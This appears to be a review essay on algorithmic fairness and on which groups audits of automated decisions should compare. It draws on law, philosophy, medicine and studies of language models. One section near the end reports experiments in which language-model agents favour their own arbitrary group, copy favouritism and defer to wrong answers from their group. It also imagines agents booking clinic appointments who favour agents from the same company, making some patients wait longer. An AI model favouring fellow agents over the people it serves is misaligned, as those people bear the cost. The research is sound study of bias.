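A court that required all four would protect very few groups, and one that accepted any of them would protect a great many.

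Foran argues that a personal characteristic should be a protected ground if and only if it is generally morally irrelevant and socially salient, in the sense that people who have it are widely regarded as unequal. Academic qualifications fail the first condition because they are often a good reason to choose one applicant over another. Hair colour generally meets the first but fails the second. Immutability and group disadvantage often accompany protected grounds, but Foran does not think a ground needs either.

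The word "generally" allows for exceptions. An employer might reasonably refuse to cast a white actor as a Black character, because race matters to the part. Foran also separates the reasons for listing a ground from the reasons for banning a particular act. For example, a customer who avoids Black-owned shops may be doing wrong but does not break the law.

Body weight plausibly meets this test, because it is irrelevant to most jobs and prejudice against fat people is widespread. Kaltoft had to argue that his weight was a disability, but on Foran's account weight might deserve to be a protected ground of its own.

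### Dog owners, sad teenagers and slow scrollers

Automated systems also use groups that have much weaker claims. Wachter's examples include dog owners, sad teenagers, video gamers, gamblers, single parents and the poor. Some come from advertising. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that data brokers, which trade in personal information, commonly used categories such as "dog owner" and "Winter Activity Enthusiast". The Oxford Internet Institute's *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes* adds people who scroll slowly. Other groups have no ordinary description because a system defines them by pixels in a picture or movements of a mouse.

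Wachter calls all of these algorithmic groups, but some of them have a lot of social meaning. People treat the poor differently in many settings. Most single parents are women, so a rule against single parents may be indirect sex discrimination. The list of protected groups may just need to include groups like these. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, examine such gaps in European law, and Wachter cites their view that socio-economic background could become a "suspect" ground. It is harder to argue for adding slow scrollers to the list.

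Wachter finds that algorithmic groups typically fail most of the usual tests for legal protection. People can give up gambling or learn to scroll faster. If a trait helps a system predict something, it is not obviously irrelevant. Slow scrollers have no history of oppression and don't think of themselves as a community.

The law's idea of what makes discrimination wrong also offers little help to groups that only algorithms recognise. On Wachter's reading, the wrong involves treating one group as worth less than another, and a programmer who has never thought about people who scroll slowly cannot look down on them. Many scholars say instead that the law should create a level playing field between groups, but for algorithmic groups it may be impossible to show who has been oppressed or who receives better treatment.

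Wachter still thinks groups that only algorithms recognise deserve protection, because their members can lose the same things as members of listed groups. Theories of equality differ in many ways, but they share a commitment to basic freedoms and to access to goods and services. Someone who misses out on a job or a university place because of how they scroll loses as much as someone who misses out because of their religion.

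### Artificial immutability

A pupil who wants to go to university knows that grades count and can work for better ones. A slow scroller could easily scroll faster, but has no idea that it would help. Wachter calls this artificial immutability. The trait is changeable in principle, but the way the system uses it makes it unchangeable in practice. In Wachter's view, good decision criteria are stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable, and five features of AI systems undermine them:

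- Opacity: an applicant cannot find out which criteria the system used.
- Vagueness: she learns something about the criteria, such as that "online behaviour" counts, but not enough to act on.
- Instability: the criteria change before she can adapt to them.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the system relies on things she does not control or notice, such as tiny movements of the mouse.
- Lack of a social concept: nobody has a word or an idea for the group, so she cannot tell that she belongs to it or find others in the same position.

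The theory explains well why immutability matters. People can't plan their lives around a criterion they can't control, whether because of their biology or someone's software. But it doesn't determine which groups a fairness criterion should compare. If a system is opaque and unstable, nobody can control how it assesses them, including the fast scrollers who get the job. The obvious remedies would therefore apply to everyone. Organisations could disclose their criteria, keep them stable and let people challenge them. American credit law already requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons, at least on request. Wachter's own proposals also emphasise people's control over decision criteria, and draw on earlier work about a "right to reasonable inferences".

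Wachter goes too far in claiming that AI makes good criteria effectively impossible to meet. Some automated systems are simple enough for a lender to publish as a table of points, which can stay unchanged for years. Artificial immutability is a strong objection to complicated and secret systems, but not to automated decisions in general.

### When the same person loses everywhere

If discrimination requires systematic disadvantage, slow scrollers suffer discrimination only when many decisions go against them or the effects build up, so one employer's odd rule about scrolling is not enough. Nobody has yet shown that this happens to any algorithmic group, which makes it hard for legislators to know which ones to protect. Legislators could instead try to stop software from repeatedly disadvantaging the same individuals, whatever they have in common.

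In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman give a reason to focus on individuals. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself. An employer who relied on a meaningless pattern would reject some good applicants, but they could apply elsewhere. The problem arises when many employers use the same system, or systems based on the same data, because one arbitrary rule can then exclude a person from a wide range of opportunities.

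Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20% of them. For the table, also suppose that each software system serves the same number of employers and always gives the same person the same answer, and that different systems' errors are unrelated.

| Different systems in use | Share of people rejected everywhere | People rejected by all ten employers |
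|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2¹⁰ | Almost certainly none |
| 5 | 0.2⁵ | 0.3 on average |
| 2 | 0.2² | 40 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 200 |

Each employer makes 200 wrongful rejections in every row, so an auditor who examined one employer at a time would see no difference between the rows. The error rate could also be the same for women and men, and for every other group on the list. Creel and Hellman observe that a system can satisfy the common fairness criteria and still repeatedly misjudge the same people. Systems that learn from similar data will share some errors, so five suppliers may offer much less variety than the table suggests.

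Employers could reduce the harm by interviewing some rejected people at random. If each of the ten interviewed a random 10% of the people whom a shared system rejected, a wrongly rejected person would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting no interview. About 70 people would then be shut out, compared with 200 before. The employers would have to interview more people who could not do the job, so they would need some reason to agree to this.

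Eidelson argues that disadvantages add up for Black Americans because employers, neighbours and the police all recognise the same category. Widely used software could also make disadvantages add up for slow scrollers, even though nobody recognises them as a group. It would then matter less that the trait has no social meaning, because each employer using the software would put the same people at a disadvantage. A single employer could not detect this from its own records. Someone would have to follow the same applicants across many employers, but would not need to know their race, their sex or how fast they scroll.

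## The view that groups are social relations and not personal attributes

The bank's records in the opening example have one column for sex and another for migration status. Writers who disagree about which columns to check mostly agree that each one records an attribute a person has. Some critics instead hold that race and sex consist of social practices, such as who does which jobs, who lives where and what people expect of one another. On this view, the entry in a person's record results from those practices and does not cause them.

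American citizenship law illustrates this view. An act of 1790 allowed free white immigrants to become citizens, so courts later had to decide who was white. Benthall and Haynes recount two of the decisions in *Racial categories in machine learning*. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned down Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, ruling that he was not "Caucasian". A year later it changed the test and turned down Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white.

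How society treats people can also change how they classify themselves. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* cites research suggesting that Americans who lose their jobs or go to prison may become more likely to report a darker racial category in surveys. A researcher who uses self-reported race to explain who goes to prison may therefore be relying on answers that imprisonment influenced.

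### Changing a person's sex and nothing else

Some fairness criteria depend on what would have happened if a person's sex had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that these criteria are based on a mistaken idea of what sex is.

One of their examples comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s accepted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied to its graduate school. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. These invented figures have the same totals:

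| | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 188 of 400 (47%) | 47 of 100 (47%) |
| English | 32 of 100 (32%) | 128 of 400 (32%) |
| Both | 220 of 500 (44%) | 175 of 500 (35%) |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses such cases with causal diagrams. Let S be an applicant's sex, C the choice of department and D the decision. Pearl's diagram corresponds to two equations:

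C = f(S)
D = g(S, C).

Sex affects the decision directly, through the second equation, and indirectly, through the choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst holds the department fixed at mathematics and changes the sex on the form. In the table, the chance of acceptance is 47% for both sexes, so the direct effect is zero. If discrimination means a direct effect of sex, this university does not discriminate.

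The calculation assumes modularity, which means that an analyst could change one equation without changing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails for sex. In our society, they write, "math is a male-y thing", and that is part of what it means to be a man or a woman. If equal numbers of women and men studied mathematics and nobody expected anything else, the word "male" on a form would mean something different to an admissions officer. The analyst would have imagined a society with different sex categories, and it isn't clear what that shows about discrimination in ours.

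They explain the point with religion. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what Catholicism is, rather than something Catholicism causes. Philosophers call this a constitutive relation. An individual Catholic can reject the belief or skip Mass. But if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion, whereas modularity implies that only one detail would have changed.

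Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also use this account to explain why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning. Sex has social meaning because of practices such as steering women away from mathematics. These practices, which Pearl's diagram shows as separate effects of sex, are therefore the reason anyone worries about the direct effect.

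The argument is a good reply to anyone who concludes from a zero direct effect that a university has done nothing wrong. It is less convincing as an objection to measuring direct effects at all. If the mathematics department had accepted 47% of men and 30% of equally qualified women, the comparison would reveal a problem whatever sex consists of. The argument is also only a weak objection to criteria such as equal selection rates, which don't require anyone to imagine changing a person's sex.

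*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) replies that something made up of social relations can still be a cause. The temperature of a gas consists of the motion of its molecules, yet a rise in temperature makes the gas expand. Race can likewise be made up of lower-level attributes and relations between people and still cause worse treatment. The paper distinguishes membership in a category from the norms that make the category what it is, and either may affect how a person fares. In the table, being a woman makes no difference within a department, but norms about mathematics may explain why only 100 of the 500 women applied there. An investigation could look for both causes.

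### What a race column leaves out

Hanna and colleagues describe race as a "structural, institutional, and relational phenomenon". They object that fairness criteria treat racial groups as interchangeable and ignore the hierarchy between them.

They also think that "race" covers several variables, which can differ for the same person. They adapt a list by the sociologist Wendy Roth, shortened here:

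| What the record contains | What it may be suitable for studying |
|---|---|
| How people describe their race in their own words | Voting, friendships |
| The box they tick on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| What others see at first glance | Racial profiling |
| What others infer from an accent or surname | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| What people think others see | Perceived discrimination |

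Researchers may not know which of these their data contain. Hanna and colleagues found that even ProPublica's reporters did not know how the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had decided the race of the defendants in the COMPAS data, the field's best-known dataset. The data do not show which row of the table applies.

Researchers could instead study racism directly. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The study found this serious reason to distrust the systems without comparing their outputs by race.

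Attention to error rates can also distract from what happens after an error. *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dutch authorities unfairly targeted 26,000 families over suspected childcare benefit fraud, and people with dual nationality suffered disproportionately. Equal error rates would have spread the false accusations more evenly, but the families would still have needed a way to contest them.

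Hanna and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should stop recording race. People act on racial categories whether or not a dataset contains them, and comparing a system's results across racial groups can still expose a problem.

### Finding groups from patterns of segregation

Benthall and Haynes think that designers face a dilemma. A system that ignores race will learn the inequalities in its data, while a system that uses racial labels helps to keep an unequal classification alive. Their way out starts from a cycle. People assign others to races and then separate them in housing, schools and work. The separated groups get unequal opportunities, and the unequal results make the racial categories seem real. A designer could try to interrupt this cycle by detecting the separation itself, without racial labels:

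1. Record features that lead people to assign others a race, such as skin colour, social class and national origin, as yes or no for each person.
2. Add up the features of everyone in each neighbourhood and adjust for its size.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods.
4. Score each person with those weights, and put everyone above a threshold into one group.
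5. Use the result as A in an ordinary fairness criterion.

Suppose a town has four neighbourhoods of equal size:

| Neighbourhood | Has a foreign-born parent | Has a low income | Is female |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| East | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| South | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| West | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The method gives a foreign-born parent a weight of 0.83, a low income 0.56 and being female 0. A person with the first two features scores 1.39. With a threshold of 0.7, the group contains everyone with a foreign-born parent. With a threshold of 1, it contains only those who also have a low income. Someone still has to choose the features and the threshold. The method also cannot separate people by sex in this town, because women and men live together everywhere. Benthall and Haynes designed it only for race.

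They sketch a second version for social networks, which adds up the features of each pair of connected people. This version can pick out the wrong feature. Suppose 10% of people are migrants who befriend only one another, while half of all people have low incomes and income is unrelated to friendship or migration. If everyone has the same number of friends, the number of low-income people in a connected pair varies more (a variance of 0.50) than the number of migrants (0.36). The method would then group people by income, even though migration completely divides the network.

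Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested either version. They suggest checking whether the groups match recognised racial categories, but a designer would need racial labels to do that. If the method found a division nobody had recognised, they would count it as a useful discovery.

Hanna and colleagues object that replacing race with something similar fails to address the problem, because employers and police officers will go on using race. They add that groups based on housing may be a poor guide to discrimination in courts or schools. They also argue that people will probably still interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry results despite geneticists' warnings.

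The third objection is particularly strong because the method starts from skin colour and national origin. It could easily produce racial classes under another name, which would seem more authoritative because a computer produced them. An advantage of the method is that its groups would change as neighbourhoods did, while official categories can outlast the conditions that produced them. The method seems more useful for finding divisions that official categories miss than for replacing them.

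### Asking people who they are

Another way to choose groups is to ask the people whom a system affects. Belitz and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing categories*, propose this for MATHia, software that adapts mathematics lessons to each pupil. Pupils take the Twenty Statements Test, in which they answer "Who am I?" in up to 20 ways. Researchers sort the answers into categories drawn from both earlier research and the answers themselves, and use interviews to learn more. They can then compare the software's accuracy across these groups. For example, a pupil might identify as a "math person", which no law protects but which can affect how someone learns.

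*Exploring Student Identity in Adaptive Learning Systems through Qualitative Data* (Belitz, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 118 pupils in a small city in the northeastern United States. Being a student was mentioned by 67% of them, gender by 55%, and race or ethnicity by 38%. Of the 70 pupils the school recorded as African-American, 43 did not mention race or ethnicity, and the others usually called themselves Black or named a particular place of origin. Pupils who mentioned their schooling or their intellectual abilities and interests tended to complete more lessons (a rank correlation of 0.23). Mentions of gender or race had almost no correlation with lessons completed.

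That does not show that gender and race made no difference. The researchers compared pupils who mentioned gender with pupils who did not, not girls with boys. Pupils who do well in mathematics may also be more likely to describe themselves as good students, so the correlation does not show which came first. The test mainly measures psychological salience, and pupils who take it at school are likely to think of themselves as students. A teacher can treat a girl differently even if she never thinks to mention her gender.

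*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) later used the same test to check for bias in four programs that infer pupils' emotions from their actions in MATHia. Each score below is the chance that a program ranks a random moment with the emotion above a random moment without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

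| Emotion | Group | Score | Comparison group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Girls | 0.62 | Boys | 0.72 |
| Confusion | West African pupils | 0.55 | Pupils who named another race or origin | 0.66 |
| Boredom | Pupils with a positive view of themselves as learners | 0.56 | Pupils who did not mention learning | 0.72 |

A standard list would have included sex, but probably not the other two comparisons. The evidence is thin, though, because only 95 of the 219 pupils who took the test were in the final analysis, and some groups had about ten members. Nasiar and colleagues treat the gaps as signals of where to look in larger samples. The sample had too few pupils from South Asia, East Asia or South America to analyse any of these groups separately. Categories that come from people's own words have the same problem of small groups as a search through every combination of attributes.

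Categories drawn from pupils' answers also don't transfer easily. A bank has little use for "good at math", and two schools may end up with categories that nobody can compare. Belitz and colleagues reply that they want a procedure others can adapt, not a universal list. Combining pupils' answers with established categories would keep some comparisons possible, but it takes far more work than using a school's existing records.

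### Personas

Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten (2024), in *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”*, worry that researchers who turn self-descriptions into categories will again study each category in isolation. They propose personas, fictional people who stand for larger groups of users. One persona from earlier design research, "Lea", is an ambitious, organised woman with two children and a husband who works part-time. She networks strategically and finds gender stereotypes annoying. Decker and colleagues draw on Tajfel's social identity theory and point out that people get part of their identity from their professions or sports clubs. They want affected people to help write the personas, and developers to use them when designing, building and testing a system.

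Developers who picture Lea may notice a problem they would miss in a column marked "female". But nobody can calculate a selection rate for Lea without first deciding which real applicants resemble her, perhaps mothers who work full-time, and an auditor who does that is grouping people by attributes again. Personas are therefore better suited to suggesting comparisons than to replacing them. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that personas are expensive, depend on the setting and can reproduce stereotypes, and they had not yet tested the idea in algorithmic fairness.

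### The risks of collecting identity data, and of not collecting it

Crude categories are sometimes the only way to see a disparity. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) gives the example of COVID-19 in the United States. The national public health agency asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but many state and local authorities left it out, so the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino communities remained largely hidden until the data improved. Broad racial labels would have revealed the problem sooner, even though they describe anyone's identity poorly.

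Collecting such data can also harm the people it describes. Andrus and Villeneuve mention Grindr, a dating app, whose users became much less willing to share their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. Organisations also reuse old data for new purposes. The US government developed a tool in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and plan their rehabilitation. In March 2020 it told prison officials to use the tool to decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

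Detailed answers to "Who am I?" may make these risks worse, because an unusual combination of answers can identify a person even without a name. Nasiar and colleagues wrote "West African" instead of the pupils' actual nationality so that readers could not work out which school district took part.

Encryption allows an organisation to compare groups without seeing any individual's answers, but it does not help people whom the categories describe badly or stop a company from choosing the definition of fairness that makes its system look best. For these problems, Andrus and Villeneuve suggest data cooperatives, in which members pool their data and decide how others may use it, or trusts that manage the data on members' behalf. Members could choose the categories as well as the fairness test. But their decisions could affect people who never joined, since a company can use some people's data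 to make inferences about others like them. Andrus and Villeneuve also doubt that companies will work with such bodies unless someone outside forces them to take discrimination seriously.

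## Whether automated systems treat socially meaningful groups worse than other groups

The disagreement over which groups to check is partly factual. Automated systems mostly learn from records of what people have written and decided. If people treat migrants badly, a system trained on those records will probably treat migrants badly too, but it is unlikely to mistreat an arbitrary group, such as people whose reference number ends in 7. However, a system can also use any pattern that helps it predict, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to how people treat one another. An auditor who checked only socially meaningful groups could therefore miss some of the harm.

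Osborne, Omrani and Dehghani (2023) describe in *The Sins of the Parents Are to Be Laid Upon the Children* how bias can pass from people to systems. Records reflect past inequality, and the people who label training examples bring their own views. Engineers often have to replace what they want to measure with something they can count. COMPAS, for example, drew on the earlier arrests of defendants and their families, and heavily policed communities have more arrests. This is a good reason to expect social meaning to matter, but it doesn't show how much it matters compared with other sources of error.

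### A Dutch street language

Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in cities with many migrants. It borrows words, such as *doekoe* for money, from Surinamese, Moroccan and Antillean languages and from English. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly people and language models associate Straattaal with migrants.

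83 native speakers of Dutch took an Implicit Association Test, in which they sorted words and names as quickly as possible with two keys. People are usually faster when two things they associate share a key. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, which indicates a strong link between Straattaal words and names such as Mohamed and Samira. On a 100-point scale, the same people rated Straattaal 45 points closer to "with migration background" than they rated Standard Dutch.

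Seven language models then did the same rating task and a word test. In the word test, a model received two names, one typical of migrants and one not, and assigned each word on a list to one of them. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency. Another 40 people later took a shorter version.

| | Word test | Rating gap for migration background |
|---|---|---|
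| People | 0.84 | 45 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 |

The correlation between a model's ratings and people's ranged from 0.37 to 0.94. The two models with the strongest associations in the word test were large commercial ones, perhaps because they process Straattaal better.

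A model can associate Straattaal with the people who tend to speak it without being prejudiced, but the association becomes harmful if the model rates the speakers lower or treats them worse. The human participants rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than Standard Dutch. The models rated Straattaal about 68 points more favourably, relative to Standard Dutch, when told to answer as a user of it than as a non-user. Real users and non-users differed by only about 21 points, so the models greatly exaggerated the disagreement between the two groups.

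The models in the Straattaal study made no decisions about people. Oldenhof and colleagues cite research by Bui and colleagues on German dialects, in which similar associations affected simulated hiring decisions. This is closer to harm, although no real jobs were involved. The Straattaal study also had no comparison with an invented vocabulary that lacks social meaning, so it shows that models learn a real social association, but not that they treat its targets worse than an arbitrary group.

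### "We" and "they"

Other researchers have looked for a general preference for "us" over "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences with openings such as "We are", and found patterns of in-group favouritism and out-group hostility like those in people. The 2023 preprint of the same title compares the models with human-written sentences from four large collections of web text, all of which contained the same bias. The preference for "we" was statistically indistinguishable from the human average in 44 models, as was the hostility to "they" in 42. Models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to "they", but their preference for "we" was not significantly weaker.

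*New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias* (Iyer, 2024) describes further experiments in which Hu's team raised or lowered the bias by changing the training data. This supports the view that models learn the bias from human text. But "they" can refer to anyone, so these results cannot show which groups the models treat worst.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, used 660 prompts naming 165 identities, including religions, professions and political views. They measured bias by how much more likely a model was to continue with happy words than with unhappy ones, then traced which of its internal connections contributed most to that difference. Altering those connections reduced the bias more than altering the same number of random ones, but it also made the models considerably worse at judging grammar, completing everyday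 scenarios and predicting ordinary text. The four models, from the GPT-2 and Llama families, are small and old by current standards. If newer ones are similar, developers cannot remove this bias by altering those connections without damaging many of the models' other abilities.

### Warmth and competence

Some researchers have tried to reduce bias without listing the groups it affects. They use the stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. According to this model, stereotypes differ mainly in how warm and how competent they make a group seem. Warmth is about the group's intentions, such as whether its members seem friendly and trustworthy, and competence is about their ability to act on those intentions. Many people see the elderly as warm but not very competent, and the rich as competent but cold. In Fiske's account, groups seem competent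 if they have high status and cold if they compete with one's own.

These dimensions also appear in text. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) presents a method for placing words on the two dimensions and compares stereotypes in a language dataset with those from psychological surveys. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022), Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues used the dimensions to change how a system represents words.

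Their method works on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with related meanings lie close together. Earlier methods found a "gender direction" from pairs such as "father" and "mother". Omrani and colleagues instead used 15 pairs for warmth, such as "sociable" and "unsociable", and 15 for competence, such as "able" and "unable". The simplest way to remove a direction v from a word w is

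w′ = w − ⟨w, v⟩v,

where v has length 1 and ⟨w, v⟩ measures how far the word lies along it. A gentler version, partial projection, removes most of this component from ordinary words but leaves more of it in words that the direction helps to define.

To test the result for gender, Omrani and colleagues ranked professions by how close they were to words for men, ranked them again by closeness to words for women, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order is the same for both. They did the equivalent for race and age. With partial projection, the correlations were:

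| | Before | After using that attribute's own word list | After using warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Race | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The general method did almost as well as three separate lists of words for gender, race and age. It also did less damage to the score on a standard test of analogies, which fell from 0.39 to 0.29, compared with 0.25 when the three lists were combined.

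However, these gains depend heavily on partial projection. With the simple formula, warmth and competence raised the correlation for age only from 0.30 to 0.34, while a list of age words raised it to 0.60. On a second test, which counts unbiased analogies, the general method with partial projection made the results for gender and age slightly worse, though Omrani and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences on this test.

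Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, tested the idea on models that represent a word differently depending on its sentence. Words for warmth and competence captured bias better than words for pleasantness, so the two dimensions seem to capture more than general liking. A little further training reduced the model's stereotypes without making it worse at other tasks. Omrani, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2023) tested a later version of the original method in *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model*, and it again performed about as well as methods designed for particular groups.

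This work partly answers the objection that people who list groups will forget some. A developer who reduces bias along these two dimensions may also help a group that nobody thought to name. But the method still relies on social meaning, because it can only remove stereotypes that people hold. It would not help slow scrollers, for example, because nobody thinks of them as cold or incompetent.

### Errors without a stereotype

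Medicine provides the best evidence that social meaning is not enough. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Sixty-six compared demographic groups, most often by sex (49) or by race or ethnicity (47). Fourteen used socioeconomic groups, such as people with different kinds of insurance, ten used medical groups, and four used technical or institutional groups, such as patients scanned on different machines. None of the 73 studies compared groups by disability, although many laws prohibit disability discrimination.

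Mahamadou and colleagues also talked to 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford's hospitals were considering. Among other things, they asked who might be more likely to be harmed.

- LabAlert predicts when a patient's next laboratory test will show little change, so that doctors can skip it. Clinicians worried about patients on blood thinners, chemotherapy or dialysis, whose results can change quickly or need close watching.
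- HeartRead looks for a rare heart disease in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A developer pointed out that a pattern that suggests disease in most people can be normal in young Black athletes.
- SendOff predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Interviewees worried about patients who are poor or speak little English. A developer said that earlier versions had worked less well for people with diabetes or mental illness, among others.

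Three of the 11 groups produced by the interviews have obvious social meaning: young Black athletes, people with limited English and people of low socioeconomic status. None of the 73 studies had examined patients with limited English, which shows that the usual lists are incomplete but doesn't undermine the idea that social meaning matters. The other eight groups are mostly medical. If LabAlert fails for dialysis patients, it is probably because dialysis makes blood results fluctuate, and prejudice need not be involved.

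Most of these groups came from people's concerns rather than measured errors. Mahamadou and colleagues cite firmer evidence from Brown-Mulry and colleagues, who evaluated a breast cancer screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The system performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age, but worse for some groups defined by features of the image or the disease, so an auditor who checked only a standard list of groups would have passed it.

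However, medical and social groups can overlap. Mahamadou and colleagues also report that improving breast cancer prediction for women with dense breast tissue reduced disparities for Black patients. Checking how well a system works for a medical group may therefore be a good way to help a social group.

### Arbitrary groups among software agents

Experiments on language models have also used groups with no social meaning. Most of them study how agents (programs that use a language model to act and to interact with other programs) treat one another, so they provide only indirect evidence about harm to people.

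Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, put 20 agents in a simulated society and labelled half of them Kappa and half Tilon. Over 500 turns, agents complimented, criticised or cooperated with randomly chosen partners, and each act changed a trust score between 0 and 1. When the labels were hidden, none of the six models tested favoured either group. When agents could see the labels, agents from all six models came to trust their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100. The bias appeared in who received the friendly acts rather than in greater hostility overall, so counting only the types of action would not have revealed it.

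When Lee made agents compete by limiting how often they could cooperate, the bias was smaller in every model, although the limit also gave them fewer chances to show favour. From Sherif's summer camps, one might have expected competition to increase the bias.

A second paper by Lee, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, came closer to Tajfel's experiments by having agents divide points between members of arbitrary groups. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, points out that agents in this and similar studies lost nothing by being generous. Chen tested 18 models with and without the option of keeping points. The table shows, for five of these models, how much a label added to the in-group member's lead, out of 10 points.

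| Model | Agent cannot keep points | Agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

A bare label therefore matters much less when agents must give something up to be generous, and some of the newest models ignore it. But most models changed their behaviour after seeing what others did. Chen gave agents an invented history of ten rounds in which each group favoured its own members. GPT-6 Astra, which had shown no bias, then favoured its own group by 5.6 points. When the history showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, all 18 models also favoured the other group. Claude Opus 5.5 copied this generosity but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group (0.8 points).

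This resembles Bigler's summer school, where shirt colours mattered to children only if teachers used them. An arbitrary label can acquire something like social meaning among agents once they see others act on it. An auditor who knew only human society would have no reason to check that label.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compared arbitrary and meaningful groups in a single experiment. Twelve models answered questions after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. With no mention of groups, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. With groups, the figures were:

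| Division | Own group gives the wrong answer | Other group gives the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green (arbitrary) | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |

The arbitrary division had the largest effect, contrary to the idea that meaningful groups always matter more. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may explain why the models did not discount human answers. Asking the models to reason first removed most of the group effects, though a small effect remained for blue and green.

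Similarity can have the same effect as a group label. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents fictional personalities and found that the agents accepted wrong answers more readily from those with personalities similar to their own. The preference largely disappeared when the researchers hid the personality descriptions.

Such biases could harm people if agents acted on their behalf. Suppose patients' agents book appointments with clinics' agents, and each agent carries the name of the company that made it. If agents favour others from the same company, patients whose agents come from a different company than the clinic's will wait longer. None of these studies tested a situation like this, so for now they show how new group biases could arise, but not whether those biases have harmed anyone.

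### An audit that could settle the question

To find out whether social meaning predicts harm, an auditor would have to compare socially meaningful groups with other groups of the same size in the same system. Screening for disease is a good place to start, because later tests can reveal many of the system's mistakes. Suppose a system misses the disease in 20% of 10,000 patients who have it, and that 500 of them are recent migrants. The auditor could proceed as follows:

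1. Draw 1,000 random groups of 500 patients and record how far each group's miss rate differs from everyone else's.
2. Before looking at any errors, use recorded features with no obvious social meaning, such as the scanner model or the hour of the appointment, to define several hundred more groups of 500.
3. Compare the gap for migrants, and for other socially meaningful groups of that size, with both sets of gaps.
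4. Repeat the comparison for other systems that assess the same people.

The random groups show how large a gap chance alone can produce. For groups of n people out of N, with a miss rate of p, the standard deviation of the gaps is

√(p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/(N − n))),

which is 1.8 percentage points here. About 95% of random groups would have gaps of less than 3.6 points, so a gap of 8 points for migrants would be very unlikely to be an accident.

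Almost any feature connected with the disease or the equipment would produce larger gaps than random groups do, so the second step is the real test. If the gaps for socially meaningful groups are usually larger than those for scanner models and appointment times, social meaning predicts harm. If they are about the same, a short list of social groups is a poor guide to where a system fails.

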